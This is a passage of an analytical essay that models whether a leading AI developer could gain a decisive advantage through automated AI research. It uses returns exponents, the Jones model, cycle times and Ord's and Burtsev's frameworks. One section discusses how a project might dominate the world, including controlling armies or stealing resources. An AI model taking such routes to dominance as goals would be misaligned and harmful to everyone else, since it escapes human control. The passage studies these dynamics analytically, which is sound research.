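The economist Robin Hanson's argument bears mainly on L. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks innovation is rarely "lumpy", meaning that it comes mostly from many small advances and only occasionally from a big one. He also says that academic progress, measured by citations, isn't lumpy in any field. Grace quotes him as saying that in nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices, and that getting many details right mattered much more.

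Lumpiness matters because a single discovery that makes AI ten times as capable would immediately give its owner a ratio of 10. If each discovery adds only 10%, the leader needs 25 that the follower lacks to reach the same ratio. Rivals making small discoveries are unlikely to differ by that many unless one is much faster or much better at keeping secrets. Hanson also thought in that conversation that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. This now looks far too long, but his argument about small advances doesn't depend on that estimate.

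Yudkowsky's counterexamples include two DeepMind systems, AlphaGo, which broke the trend in computer Go, and AlphaFold 2, which predicted protein structures far better than specialists had expected. He also points out that a year before Bitcoin, nobody had a cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. Christiano answers that sudden improvements are easier in areas where people haven't spent much money. He expects that by the time AI can transform the world, a would-be leader will be competing with an industry that has invested trillions of dollars in research. This answer is reasonable for Go, where one large team entered a small field. It is weaker if the whole industry has overlooked the crucial idea, since an industry can spend heavily on one approach without trying the others.

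Christiano makes a separate argument about size in a guest contribution to *Superintelligence 7*. New technologies usually spread through the world, or at least through a country or wartime coalition. A small group with better technology will do research more slowly than everyone else put together, unless the technology is good enough to make up for the group's size. The group also has a reason to sell or lease the technology, because it is more useful when more people use it. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world.

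In the formula, this raises ρ. A 10,000-fold increase takes 13.3 doublings, so a team with a six-month lead would need a doubling time of about 14 days. More generally, if the leader starts with a fraction f of its rivals' combined resources and needs a ratio of ρ in total strength, the criterion becomes

L ≥ D × log₂(ρ / f)

provided that productivity multiplies the value of its resources. Each halving of the leader's size costs it one more doubling.

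A reader objects that a project wouldn't have to outproduce the whole world, because controlling something smaller, such as the world's armies, might be enough. The reader adds that the project might steal resources instead of earning them. Christiano replies that stealing works only if the project is better at theft than everyone else, and that other people are more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets. He accepts that a sudden change in what matters could be decisive. If AI research went from a minor activity to nearly all that counts, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. He thinks this is unlikely, especially if people see it coming.

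Christiano and Bostrom agree that a very fast change in capability would probably give someone a decisive advantage. They disagree mainly about the doubling time, D, and the best way to settle this is to measure how D changes as AI does more of the research. Hanson's argument could be right even if D is short, because it is about whether one developer benefits before the others do.

### What the criterion assumes

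The formula assumes that both developers follow the same path, that the lag between them is fixed, that the follower doesn't copy the leader, and that growth has no ceiling.

If the leader permanently doubles faster than the follower, the ratio keeps rising and eventually passes any ρ. For example, if the leader doubles every three months and the follower every six, the ratio goes from 2 to 10 in about 14 months.

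If the lag changes, L is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. If the follower gains ground by buying more chips, the leader's advantage is smaller than the original lead suggests.

If the follower can advance by copying, stealing or hiring, L shrinks and the leader needs a shorter doubling time to reach the same ratio.

If growth has a ceiling, the leader may stop doubling before it reaches ρ, or may reach ρ and then lose it when the follower reaches the same ceiling.

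## How the returns to self-improvement change the gap

As a developer's AI improves, it can do more research, but the remaining improvements are harder to find. The balance between these effects determines whether the doubling time shrinks or lengthens. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with a toy model in which all progress consists of AI systems writing research papers. At first, the available chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers.

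In one version of the model, each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last. The first doubling takes 2 months, the second 3 and the third 4.5, so progress slows. In the other version, each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The doublings then take 2, 1.5, 1.1 months and so on, and efficiency becomes infinite after 8 months.

Suppose a follower starts two months after the leader. In the fizzling version, each time the leader doubles its efficiency, it is twice as efficient as the follower for two months, until the follower completes the same doubling. The two are then level until the leader's next doubling, so the leader is ahead for 2 months out of 3, then 2 out of 4.5, then 2 out of 6.75. In the explosive version, the leader has doubled eight times after 7.2 months and the follower three times, so the leader is 32 times as efficient.

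Both versions fit the equation dA/dt = kA^p, where A is capability and p is the returns exponent. Capability's relative growth rate is kA^(p−1), so each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the last. The exponent is about 0.42 in the fizzling version and 1.42 in the explosive one.

The term "linear returns" (p = 1) is easy to misread, because capability grows exponentially in that case. Capability grows linearly only if p = 0, when a better AI improves no faster than a worse one.

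### A fixed lead under each kind of returns

Suppose the follower reaches each level of capability a fixed time L after the leader. If p is not 1, the equation has the solution

A(t)^(1−p) = A(0)^(1−p) + (1−p)kt

When p is below 1, the leader's A^(1−p) exceeds the follower's by a constant, (1−p)kL. This difference shrinks relative to the two values as they grow, so the capability ratio falls towards 1. When p equals 1, the ratio stays at e^(kL), which equals 2^(L/D).

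With p above 1, capability in the model reaches infinity at a finite date, the singular date. If the leader has a time s left until its singular date, the follower has s + L left until its own, and

capability ratio = ((s + L) / s)^(1/(p−1))

This grows without limit as s shrinks to zero. It reaches the decisive ratio ρ when the time left is

s = L / (ρ^(p−1) − 1)

In this example, the leader starts at A = 1 with a half-year lead, and k = ln 2 per year, so A doubles every year if returns are linear.

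| Returns exponent p | Ratio after 6 months | After 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.38 | 1.24 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 1.5 | 1.46 | 2.45 | Past the singular date |

With p at 1.5, the singular date comes after about 2.89 years. The ratio passes 10 at about 2.65 years, when the leader's capability has grown about 156-fold, and passes 1,000 six days before the singular date. After six months, though, the three ratios are within 0.1 of one another, so an observer who knew only the ratio at that point would have trouble telling a lead that will fade from one that will become overwhelming.

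Whether or not growth follows a power law, the leader and the follower are on the same path and the leader is further along it, so the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's grows exactly when the growth rate is higher at the leader's level of capability than at the follower's. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition for a rising growth rate as an elasticity above 1, meaning that a 1% increase in A raises dA/dt by more than 1%. In the power law, this elasticity is p.

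Cunningham and colleagues point out that the difficulty of finding new ideas can grow faster than the machines improve. In that case, a leader could automate all of its research and still see its advantage shrink.

### How far above 1 the exponent is

When p is only slightly above 1, the ratio does grow without limit, but the leader may have to improve enormously before a modest lead becomes decisive. Starting from A = 1, the leader's capability when the ratio reaches ρ is

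((ρ^(p−1) − 1) / ((p−1)kL))^(1/(p−1))

With the same half-year lead and the same k as before, a ratio of 10 requires the following.

| Returns exponent p | Time until the ratio is 10 | Leader's growth by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.08 | 15.6 years | 60 billion-fold |
| 1.2 | 6.4 years | 43,000-fold |
| 1.5 | 2.65 years | 156-fold |
| 2 | 1.4 years | 26-fold |

At an exponent of 1.08, the returns are superlinear, but the lead probably never becomes decisive, because software would have to become 60 billion times as efficient on the same chips, which is hard to believe. With a faster start (k four times as large), the leader needs to grow only about 1,800-fold at the same exponent, because a half-year lead already gives a ratio of about 4 at the outset.

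A fast start can make a lead decisive for a while even when returns are sublinear. Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, and suppose for illustration that full automation of AI research would cut this doubling time to one month. In one of their examples, each doubling after that takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year.

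Suppose the leader automates its research six months before the follower, and the follower keeps doubling every six months until it automates too. The ratio between them starts at 2, passes 10 after about 4.2 months and peaks at about 14 when the follower automates. It then drops below 10 within three weeks and falls to 1.8 by the end of the second year. The leader has at least a tenfold advantage for about two and a half months, which is enough if W is one month but not if it is three years.

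The returns exponent p therefore describes how the ratio changes once both developers are in the self-improvement loop. Before then, the leader can gain a large advantage whatever the value of p, because its pace jumps when AI takes over the research.

### The Jones model

Most recent estimates of p come from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. According to *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), economists first used it for the productivity of whole economies and later for particular technologies, such as computer hardware, crops and medicines. In the model,

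dA/dt = δE^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, E is research effort, and δ is a constant.

The exponent λ measures how much research speeds up when more researchers are added. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, and doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers. Some of the extra work is wasted because researchers duplicate one another's efforts. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two copies of the same paper are no more valuable than one.

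The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With constant research effort, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. AI research has already made some easy gains that it cannot repeat. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data used to train it.

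To apply the model to self-improvement, let A be the efficiency of AI software and assume that AI does all the research. Research effort is then the amount of physical computing power, C, multiplied by A. Substituting this for E gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C is constant, this is the power law with k = δC^λ and

p = 1 + λ − β

Without self-improvement, the exponent for a fixed research staff would be 1 − β. This is below 1, so a head start would gradually lose its value. The loop adds λ to the exponent because each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers. Each doubling therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ and divides it by 2^β, so growth accelerates if λ is greater than β.

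### Two quantities called r

The literature uses the letter r for two different quantities. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, r is the exponent written here as p, which equals 1 + λ − β. In Eth and Davidson's work, r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research on it, which in the Jones model is λ/β. GovAI also calls this ratio r. If software efficiency has long doubled every year while research effort has doubled every two years, the ratio is 2.

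Both quantities have their threshold at 1, since λ/β is above 1 exactly when 1 + λ − β is. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the two conditions side by side as equivalent. Away from the threshold, however, the numbers can be far apart. Substituting r = λ/β into the formula for p gives

p = 1 + λ(1 − 1/r)

*GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses default values of 0.4 for λ and 0.32 for β. Their ratio is 1.25, but the exponent p is only 1.08, so each doubling takes 95% as long as the last. Someone who mistook the ratio for the exponent would expect 84% and predict a much more explosive loop.

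The formula also shows that λ matters separately from the ratio. With a ratio of 1.25, p is 1.2 if λ is 1 but 1.08 if λ is 0.4. In the example of the half-year lead, the improvement needed is 43,000-fold in the first case and 60 billion-fold in the second. Eth and Davidson's figures assume no duplicated effort, and they note in a footnote that including it would bring every path closer to exponential growth. With a ratio of 3, for instance, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last if λ is 1, and 79% if λ is 0.5.

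According to *GATE*, the most reliable empirical estimates are usually of the ratio λ/β. If λ/β is above 1, a fixed lead would translate into a growing capability ratio as long as the model holds, but the capability ratio might not become decisive within any realistic range of improvement.

Eth and Davidson also point out that people might hold growth close to the threshold, deliberately or by accident. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments tightened restrictions when infections rose and relaxed them when infections fell, which kept the spread of the virus near the line between growth and decline. If governments treated AI progress the same way, and all developers faced the same restrictions, a leader's advantage would stay roughly the same.

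### Why the exponent may fall as the loop runs

The Jones model assumes that λ stays the same regardless of the number of researchers. Trammell thinks this is implausible for the enormous numbers of researchers that automation would make possible. A robot factory wouldn't double its productivity in ten minutes however many of today's engineers it hired, because someone has to find, install and test improvements in sequence. AI research is also partly sequential, since many computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones.

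Trammell therefore adds another quantity, parallelization technology, which limits how much research effort a developer can use at once. Better software for coordinating teams of AI agents is an example. What happens next depends on how quickly this technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the growth in research effort, the usual result holds and superlinear returns make the ratio between leader and follower grow.
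- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than AI technology in general, the explosion still happens, but later. The ratio also takes longer to grow.
- If it improves only fast enough for exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely. A fixed lead then gives a higher ratio than before, but a constant one.

Tadepalli raises a different problem with the Jones model, in which enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. A large enough group of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead divides AI research into tasks, only some of which AI can do at first. More efficient software provides more AI labour for those tasks but doesn't help with the others.

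The tasks that AI can't do can hold research back severely. With the degree of substitution between tasks that Tadepalli uses, AI that can do half of the tasks raises research output at most about sixfold, and AI that can do 90% raises it at most about 370-fold, even with unlimited computing power. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires AI to take over the remaining tasks quickly enough, and software to become efficient enough to supply the labour for them. In the long run, whether growth accelerates depends on whichever of these two kinds of progress has the lower returns. A leader that can run a billion copies of a model but can't automate the last tenth of its research will slow down, and the ratio between it and the follower will fall.

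Experiments could be a similar bottleneck, because they use chips that software progress doesn't produce. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that if labour can't readily replace computing power in research, additional AI labour eventually stops helping. In the notation used here, p then falls to 1 − β, which is above 1 only if ideas become easier to find over time. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI.

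In an intermediate case, labour can partly replace experiments. If the computing power used for experiments accounts for a share γ of the effect of research inputs, the exponent becomes 1 + (1−γ)λ − β. When γ is one half, growth accelerates only if λ/β exceeds 2, rather than 1.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at improving some parts of the training process than others, which would produce temporary "growth spurts". Suppose training consists of two necessary processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing power needed for that process to zero, overall efficiency only doubles. A leader that goes through such a spurt first can at most double its efficiency relative to the follower's, and it loses that relative gain when the follower goes through the same spurt.

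For this reason, a period of accelerating growth is weaker evidence of a coming decisive advantage than the power law would suggest. The acceleration has to continue until the ratio reaches ρ, and it may depend on a part of the process that has little room left to improve.

### Faster than exponential without a singular date

In the power law, growth is either exponential or slower, or else it heads for infinity at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that other equations allow something in between. The simplest is

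dA/dt = A log A

The growth rate is log A, which rises with A, so capability grows faster than exponentially. But the rate rises too slowly for capability to become infinite in finite time. The logarithm of capability grows exponentially, so capability itself grows doubly exponentially.

This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity grows in proportion to the logarithm of A, as it might if researchers benefit a little from one another's discoveries. The range of such equations is narrow, and duplicated effort or ideas getting harder to find could easily push growth out of it. The range becomes much wider once one allows for the time each cycle of the loop takes.

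A leader on this path still pulls away from its follower, because the growth rate is higher at the leader's level. Suppose the logarithm of capability doubles every year and the lead is half a year. The logarithm of the leader's capability is then always 1.41 times the logarithm of the follower's, and

capability ratio = (follower's capability)^0.41

When the follower reaches 10, the leader is at 26, a ratio of 2.6. The ratio is about 17 when the follower reaches 1,000, and about 300 when the follower reaches a million. With enough room to grow, the leader can reach any ratio that would be decisive.

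On a logarithmic scale, the same leader would have a constant ratio of 1.41 and would not be pulling away, so one has to measure returns on the scale used to choose ρ.

In a similar example, growth is 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that this pattern, if it continued, would never produce a singularity. But for a leader six months ahead on this path, the ratio would pass 10 in just under seven months and then grow by about 80% every month.

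In these examples, the question of a decisive advantage is easier to answer than the question of a singularity. The ratio between leader and follower is rising now if growth is faster at the leader's level of capability than at the follower's. The leader has recently been at both levels, so its own record can supply both growth rates. Predicting whether growth is heading for infinity requires knowing the returns at every level of capability, however high, which no one can measure.

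### A lead in compute

So far the leader and the follower have had the same equipment, and the leader's only advantage has been an earlier start. In the Jones model, a leader with twice the follower's computing power progresses 2^λ times as fast at any given level of software, for as long as it has twice the chips.

Suppose the leader has c times as much computing power as the follower and this ratio doesn't change. With sublinear returns, any head start in time gradually loses its value, and the ratio in software efficiency approaches

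c^(λ/(β−λ))

With twice the chips, the ratio of the leader's software to the follower's is 2 if λ/β is 0.5, and 16 if λ/β is 0.8. Effective compute also includes the chips, so the leader ends up with 4 times as much of it as the follower in the first case and 32 times as much in the second.

Sublinear returns therefore erode a head start but not an advantage in inputs. If λ/β is 0.8, a twofold advantage in chips eventually matters more than a tenfold advantage in software, even though self-improvement is slowing down for both developers. Checking only whether λ/β is above 1 would miss this.

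The gap may take a long time to become large, however. Suppose λ is 0.8, β is 1, and both developers start with equally good software, which the follower initially improves at a rate of one doubling a year. The leader's software is only 3.8 times as efficient as the follower's after five years and 6 times after ten. If the loop runs ten times as fast for both, the ratio reaches 6 after one year.

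With linear returns, a leader with more chips has a permanently higher growth rate, so the ratio rises without limit. If λ is 0.5 and the follower doubles once a year, a leader with twice the chips passes a ratio of 10 about eight years after an equal start. With superlinear returns, the leader reaches its singular date first. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, so that p is 1.5, a leader with twice the chips reaches that date in half the time the follower needs to reach its own. By then, the follower's software has improved only fourfold since the two were level.

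If returns are sublinear, a follower that is six months behind but has twice the leader's computing power will eventually overtake the leader. With λ/β at 0.8, the follower's software will approach 16 times the efficiency of the leader's. A lead based on a few good ideas is therefore much weaker than one based on owning more data centres, unless returns are superlinear or the company with the ideas can act before its lead fades.

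The loop may also change the ratio of the leader's computing power to the follower's. Cunningham and colleagues note that better AI brings a company more revenue, which it can spend on chips and data. If λ/β is 0.8 and the leader uses its revenue to go from twice the follower's computing power to four times, the software ratio they approach rises from 16 to 256.

This economic loop can also make growth accelerate when the software loop alone is too weak to do so. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that growth becomes explosive if technological and economic feedback together overcome diminishing returns. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation of research in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. But if the other sectors sell their better chips to everyone, the follower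 benefits too, so this acceleration favours the leader most when the leader can outspend the follower or stop it from buying the chips.

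## Cycle time and the size of each step

The equation dA/dt = kA^p treats improvement as continuous, with each gain in capability speeding up research immediately. In practice, a better algorithm helps only after the developer has tested it, trained a model with it and put that model to work. The cycle time, T, is the time between one improvement and the next one it helps produce. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calls this the generation time, a term borrowed from research on populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. The step size, m, is the factor by which capability rises in one cycle.

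Cycle times vary enormously. An AI agent can redesign its own scaffold (the software that gives a model its instructions and tools) in seconds or minutes. Improving pretraining, the long first stage of a model's training, takes months. Ord expects a successor to the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips to take decades. The fastest loops probably matter least, because there is a limit to how much a better scaffold can improve an unchanged model.

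The doubling time combines the two quantities:

D = T / log₂ m

A loop that doubles capability in one month has the same doubling time as a loop that quadruples it in two. Doubling time is a convenient measure for many purposes, but it does not show how large a lead is at any given moment.

### The same doubling time, two different leads

If capability doubles every three months on average and the leader is six months ahead, the doubling-time formula gives a capability ratio of 4. The formula is exactly right if both developers improve in three-month steps that each double capability, because the leader is then always two steps ahead.

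Now suppose the leader and the follower each improve once a year, and each step multiplies capability by 16. The doubling time is still three months. If the leader completes its step in January and the follower completes the same step in July, the leader is 16 times as capable for those six months. The two are then level until the next January. The ratio alternates between 16 and 1, so its geometric mean is 4, but it is never 4 at any given time.

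With a decisive ratio of 10, the doubling-time criterion would require a lead of ten months, so it would rule out a decisive advantage in both cases. But with yearly steps, the leader exceeds the decisive ratio for six months of every year. Six months is enough if the leader needs one month to act, but not if it needs three years.

If the lead were cut to one month, the leader would still be 16 times as capable, but for only one month a year. The formula gives a ratio of 1.26. When the lead is shorter than the cycle, the step size determines the largest advantage and the lead determines how long it lasts. When the lead is longer than the cycle, the leader is L/T steps ahead, rounded up for part of each cycle and down for the rest. Real developers also make smaller improvements between their big ones, so the gap between them changes more gradually.

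Large steps make a lead less reliable, too. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models a loop in which improvements of a fixed size arrive at random, and arrive more often as capability rises. The initial pace is set to an average of one doubling every 4.5 months. If each improvement adds 1%, the randomness averages out, and capability becomes infinite in the model after 15.5 to 17.9 months in 90% of cases. If each improvement doubles capability, the range is 9.7 to 31.9 months.

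These distributions also give a rough idea of how often a follower would overtake the leader by luck alone. Suppose the follower starts six months after the leader and their luck is independent. The follower then has practically no chance of reaching the singular date first if each step is a 1% improvement, but about one chance in four if each step is a doubling.

### Why singular growth needs ever-shorter cycles

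Ord replaces the continuous equation with one that counts cycles. If A_n is capability after n cycles and f(A_n) is the amount that a system of that capability adds in the next cycle, then

A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n)

If each cycle adds f(A) = A² and capability starts at 2, it reaches 6 after one cycle, 42 after two, 1,806 after three and about 3.3 million after four. The continuous equation with the same returns and starting point reaches infinity after half a cycle. With discrete cycles, capability stays finite, because only finitely many cycles fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

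A leader in this example can still get a decisive advantage. If it is one cycle ahead, it starts out 3 times as capable as the follower, then becomes 7, 43 and 1,807 times as capable over the next three cycles. The doubling time shrinks towards zero even though every cycle takes the same time, so a falling doubling time doesn't show that cycles are getting shorter.

Ord then lets the cycles differ in length, with the nth cycle taking T_n, and proves that growth is singular exactly when two conditions both hold:

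- The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite.
- A_n grows without bound as n increases.

If the sum of the cycle times is infinite, the developer completes only finitely many cycles by any given date, so capability is still finite then. If capability has an upper bound, even infinitely many cycles can't push it past that bound. If the sum is finite and capability has no upper bound, capability passes any given level after a finite number of cycles, all of which finish before the date given by the sum.

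To produce a singularity, cycles must shorten fast enough that their total length is finite. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on add up to an infinite time, while cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 years and so on add up to two years. The size of each step hardly matters. Ord gives one example with cycles of 1/n years in which each cycle multiplies A by 2^A, and another with cycles of 1/n^1.01 years in which the nth cycle adds only 1/n. Only the second has a singularity, even though its steps are much smaller.

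Whether growth has a singularity is a poor guide to whether it gives a decisive advantage. If both examples start from A = 1, the one without a singularity reaches 2,048 in under two years and a number with 620 digits about three months later. By then the one with a singularity has reached only about 3, and it needs roughly a century to reach its singular date. Long before that date, a developer on the first path would have an overwhelming lead over one on the second.

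In an older example, cycles shrink fast enough for speed to become infinite in a finite time. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) asked what would happen if AI did the research that makes computers better. In Ord's simplified version, computers take two years to double in speed. The AI researchers run on those computers, so they also work twice as fast, and the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years.

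Solomonoff's own version assumes that the cost of computing halves every four years and adds a budget for buying AI researchers. If a year's budget at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human computer science community, the equations reach infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget, they take about 11. He treated the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but thought that growth of at least a hundredfold was very likely in those 11 years.

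In the four-year version, a six-month lead gives very little advantage for most of the time. The leader is never more than twice as far along as the follower until three months before the singular date, and is more than 10 times as far along only when 23 days are left. To reach that point, the leader has to develop and install a new generation of computers in 23 days, when the first generation took two years.

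### The effect of a minimum cycle time

Suppose, in the same example, that no generation of computers can take less than three months. The leader then settles into one doubling every three months. Its six-month lead equals two doublings, so it stays four times as far along as the follower and never reaches ten times.

More generally, if cycles can't take less than T_min and every step multiplies capability by the same m, growth ends up as a fast exponential and the capability ratio is at most about

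m^(L / T_min)

When L isn't a whole number of cycles, the ratio exceeds this value for part of each cycle, as in the example with yearly steps. For a six-month lead, the caps are as follows.

| Minimum cycle time | m = 1.5 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 months | 2.25 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 month | 11 | 64 | 4,096 |

Training time partly limits how short the cycle can be. Training a leading model took about three months in early 2025, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A developer can shorten this by using a gain in efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time, so some of the reduction in cycle time comes from taking smaller steps.

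On Forethought's central estimate, AI software has to double about five times before software research goes twice as fast. One more doubling halves the training time, so the whole cycle becomes twice as fast after six doublings instead of five. This assumes developers can spread training over enough chips at once. Retraining slows progress much more if AI takes over research suddenly, while training runs are still long. In a simulation that starts with a 100-day run, retraining delays the singular date from about 5 months to about 16. Better prompts, better tools and cheaper ways of running a model avoid the delay because they don't require a new model.

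The research group Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop around 2027, when runs reach about nine months, because longer runs don't make economic sense. If a developer with a six-month lead trains for nine months, its cycle is longer than its lead, so the size of its next step would matter more than its doubling time.

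Ord thinks a minimum cycle time is very likely, and describes an intelligence explosion in four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at its usual pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and cycles get shorter, so the growth rate rises.
3. Cycles can't get any shorter, and capability grows at a much faster exponential rate.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and growth slows down.

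For a leader with a fixed lead in time, the ratio is constant in phase 1, rises in phase 2, levels off in phase 3 and falls in phase 4. The ratio can become large without a singularity. Suppose capability doubles once a year in phase 1 and the loop eventually runs ten times as fast. A six-month lead then gives a ratio of 1.41 at the human pace of phase 1 and 32 at the machine pace of phase 3, if phase 3 lasts long enough for both developers to be in it.

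The plateau in phase 3 depends on each cycle multiplying capability by the same factor. If each cycle adds a fixed amount instead, growth becomes linear and the ratio drifts back towards 1. If the factor increases with each cycle, the ratio keeps rising however long a cycle takes.

### When a gain produces a larger gain

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a condition for steps to grow. He measures capability on a logarithmic scale and asks what happens to a small extra gain as it passes through the loop. He borrows the idea of a reproduction number from epidemiology, where it is the number of people each patient infects:

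R = χa / σ

(This R is not Bostrom's recalcitrance.) The recursive gain, a, is how much an improvement in AI would speed up research if there were no bottlenecks. χ is the share of that speed-up that remains after testing, integration, training and deployment. The hardening rate, σ, is how much harder further progress becomes as capability rises.

Suppose an improvement could speed up research by 10%, but half of that benefit is lost because people can't review the AI's work fast enough, leaving a 5% speed-up. If the improvement also makes the next one 4% harder to find, R is 5/4, or 1.25, and the gain grows with each pass through the loop. If only 30% of the benefit survives, R is 3/4, or 0.75, and the gain shrinks.

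The threshold is R = 1. At that value, steps stay the same size and the ratio levels off at m^(L/T_min); above it, the steps grow. If nothing is lost in the pipeline, R in the Jones model is λ/β.

More staff or chips do not move this threshold by themselves. To see why, let v be the pace of progress, τ the delay before an improvement helps with research (the cycle time in this model), and ξ a small extra gain in capability. Then

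dξ/dt = −vσ ξ(t) + vχa ξ(t − τ)

The negative term is the loss as ideas get harder to find, and the positive term is the help from the gain made one delay earlier. Doubling the research effort doubles v and therefore both terms, so it doesn't change which is larger. A developer with twice the staff gets its benefits sooner but also uses up its easy ideas sooner. Extra chips can move the threshold if they change χ or a, for example by clearing a backlog of experiments that was holding back the AI's ideas.

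More effort also can't make amplification arbitrarily fast. As v rises with R above 1, the growth rate of ξ approaches

ln(R) / τ

which means that an extra gain multiplies by at most R per delay. On a logarithmic scale, a leader's advantage over its follower is an extra gain of this kind, so the limit applies to the lead as well. Take an R of 1.5 and a delay of six months, and suppose the leader is twice as capable. At the limiting speed, the logarithm of the ratio grows by half every six months, so the ratio goes from 2 to 2.8, then 4.8, then 10.4. It takes 18 months to become ten times as capable as the follower, however much the leader spends. Halving the delay would cut that to nine months.

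Burtsev derives the limit only for small gains, but Li and colleagues find the same long-run rate in a Jones model with a fixed delay. They prove that any fixed delay prevents a singularity in that model. If λ/β is above 1, the logarithm of capability still grows exponentially, at a rate of ln(λ/β) divided by the delay. With a ratio of 1.386 and a delay of three months, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. In the long run, a leader six months ahead would be about 580 times as capable as a follower that has improved a thousandfold.

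### Crossing the threshold unnoticed

As R passes 1, the growth rate of an extra gain rises smoothly from just below zero to just above it, so the change is inconspicuous. Suppose ideas become twice as hard to find every year at the current pace of progress, the delay is six months, and R has just reached 1.05. In Burtsev's equation, an extra gain then grows by about 2.6% a year and takes 27 years to double, which is too slow to notice in a chart of benchmark scores.

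Fast progress doesn't show that R is above 1 either. In one of Burtsev's simulations, R stays below 1 throughout, but the loop still shortens the time to human-level AI from 24 years to about 21. A developer can also speed up by buying more chips, without any change in the loop.

The amount of warning depends on step size. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every improvement as it arrives, knows the original pace, and has to decide whether improvements are coming at a steady or accelerating rate. To keep the error rate at 5% or less, the observer needs to see 130 improvements if each raises capability by 1%. Those take about 6.6 months, and on average ten months remain before the singular date. If each improvement doubles capability, nine are enough, but they take about 17 months and leave less than two months. A rival government would see far less than this observer, so it might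 have no useful warning.

### Measuring the cycle time

One can measure T by following an improvement from the model that helped find it to the next model that helps with research. Suppose a company's researchers start using a model on 1 January, and by March it has helped them find a better way to filter training data. They use the new filter in a training run that lasts from April to the end of June, and start working with the resulting model in mid-July. T is then six and a half months, even if the public doesn't get the new model until September.

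Release dates are a poor measure of cycle time. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* counts 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, or about one a month for each company. That is much faster than any of them could train new frontier models one after another. Counting only major releases overstates cycle time. Forethought put the gap between frontier models at one to two years in early 2025, but improvements that don't need a new model can start helping much earlier. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's public announcement.

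The cycle time is longer than the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026) explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that before this run, a company experiments at various scales, generates synthetic data, and trains models it never releases. Some of this work has to be done before an improvement can reach the next model.

When projects overlap, a less obvious mistake is to treat the time between finished models as the cycle time. A car factory may finish a car every minute even though each car takes a day to build. Similarly, a developer with several models in progress might finish one every three months while each improvement takes nine months to lead to better research. The cycle time is then nine months, and m is the total improvement over those nine months, not the improvement from one model to the next.

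Several loops run at once, and each needs its own T and m. Suppose weekly changes to the scaffold add 3% each, which alone would double capability every 5.4 months, and a new model every six months doubles it again. If the gains multiply, the overall doubling time is about 2.8 months, and a six-month lead gives the leader a capability ratio of 4.3. Once the easy scaffold gains run out, the doubling time returns to six months and the ratio falls to 2.

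Outsiders can't do most of this, because they don't know when a company starts using a model internally. Ord suggests requiring frontier developers to report their cycle times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Reporting step sizes would also help. If capability rises 2-fold in one cycle and 2.4-fold in the next, with the same staff and chips, that is evidence that R is above 1. If the company doubled its chips between the two cycles, the larger step may have come from the extra chips.

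## Estimating the returns from evidence

Because nobody can observe the returns exponent p directly, most researchers estimate the ratio λ/β, which is above 1 exactly when p is. Their data come mostly from years when people did nearly all the research, so they have to assume that AI researchers would run into diminishing returns at the same rate.

### Past progress and past research effort

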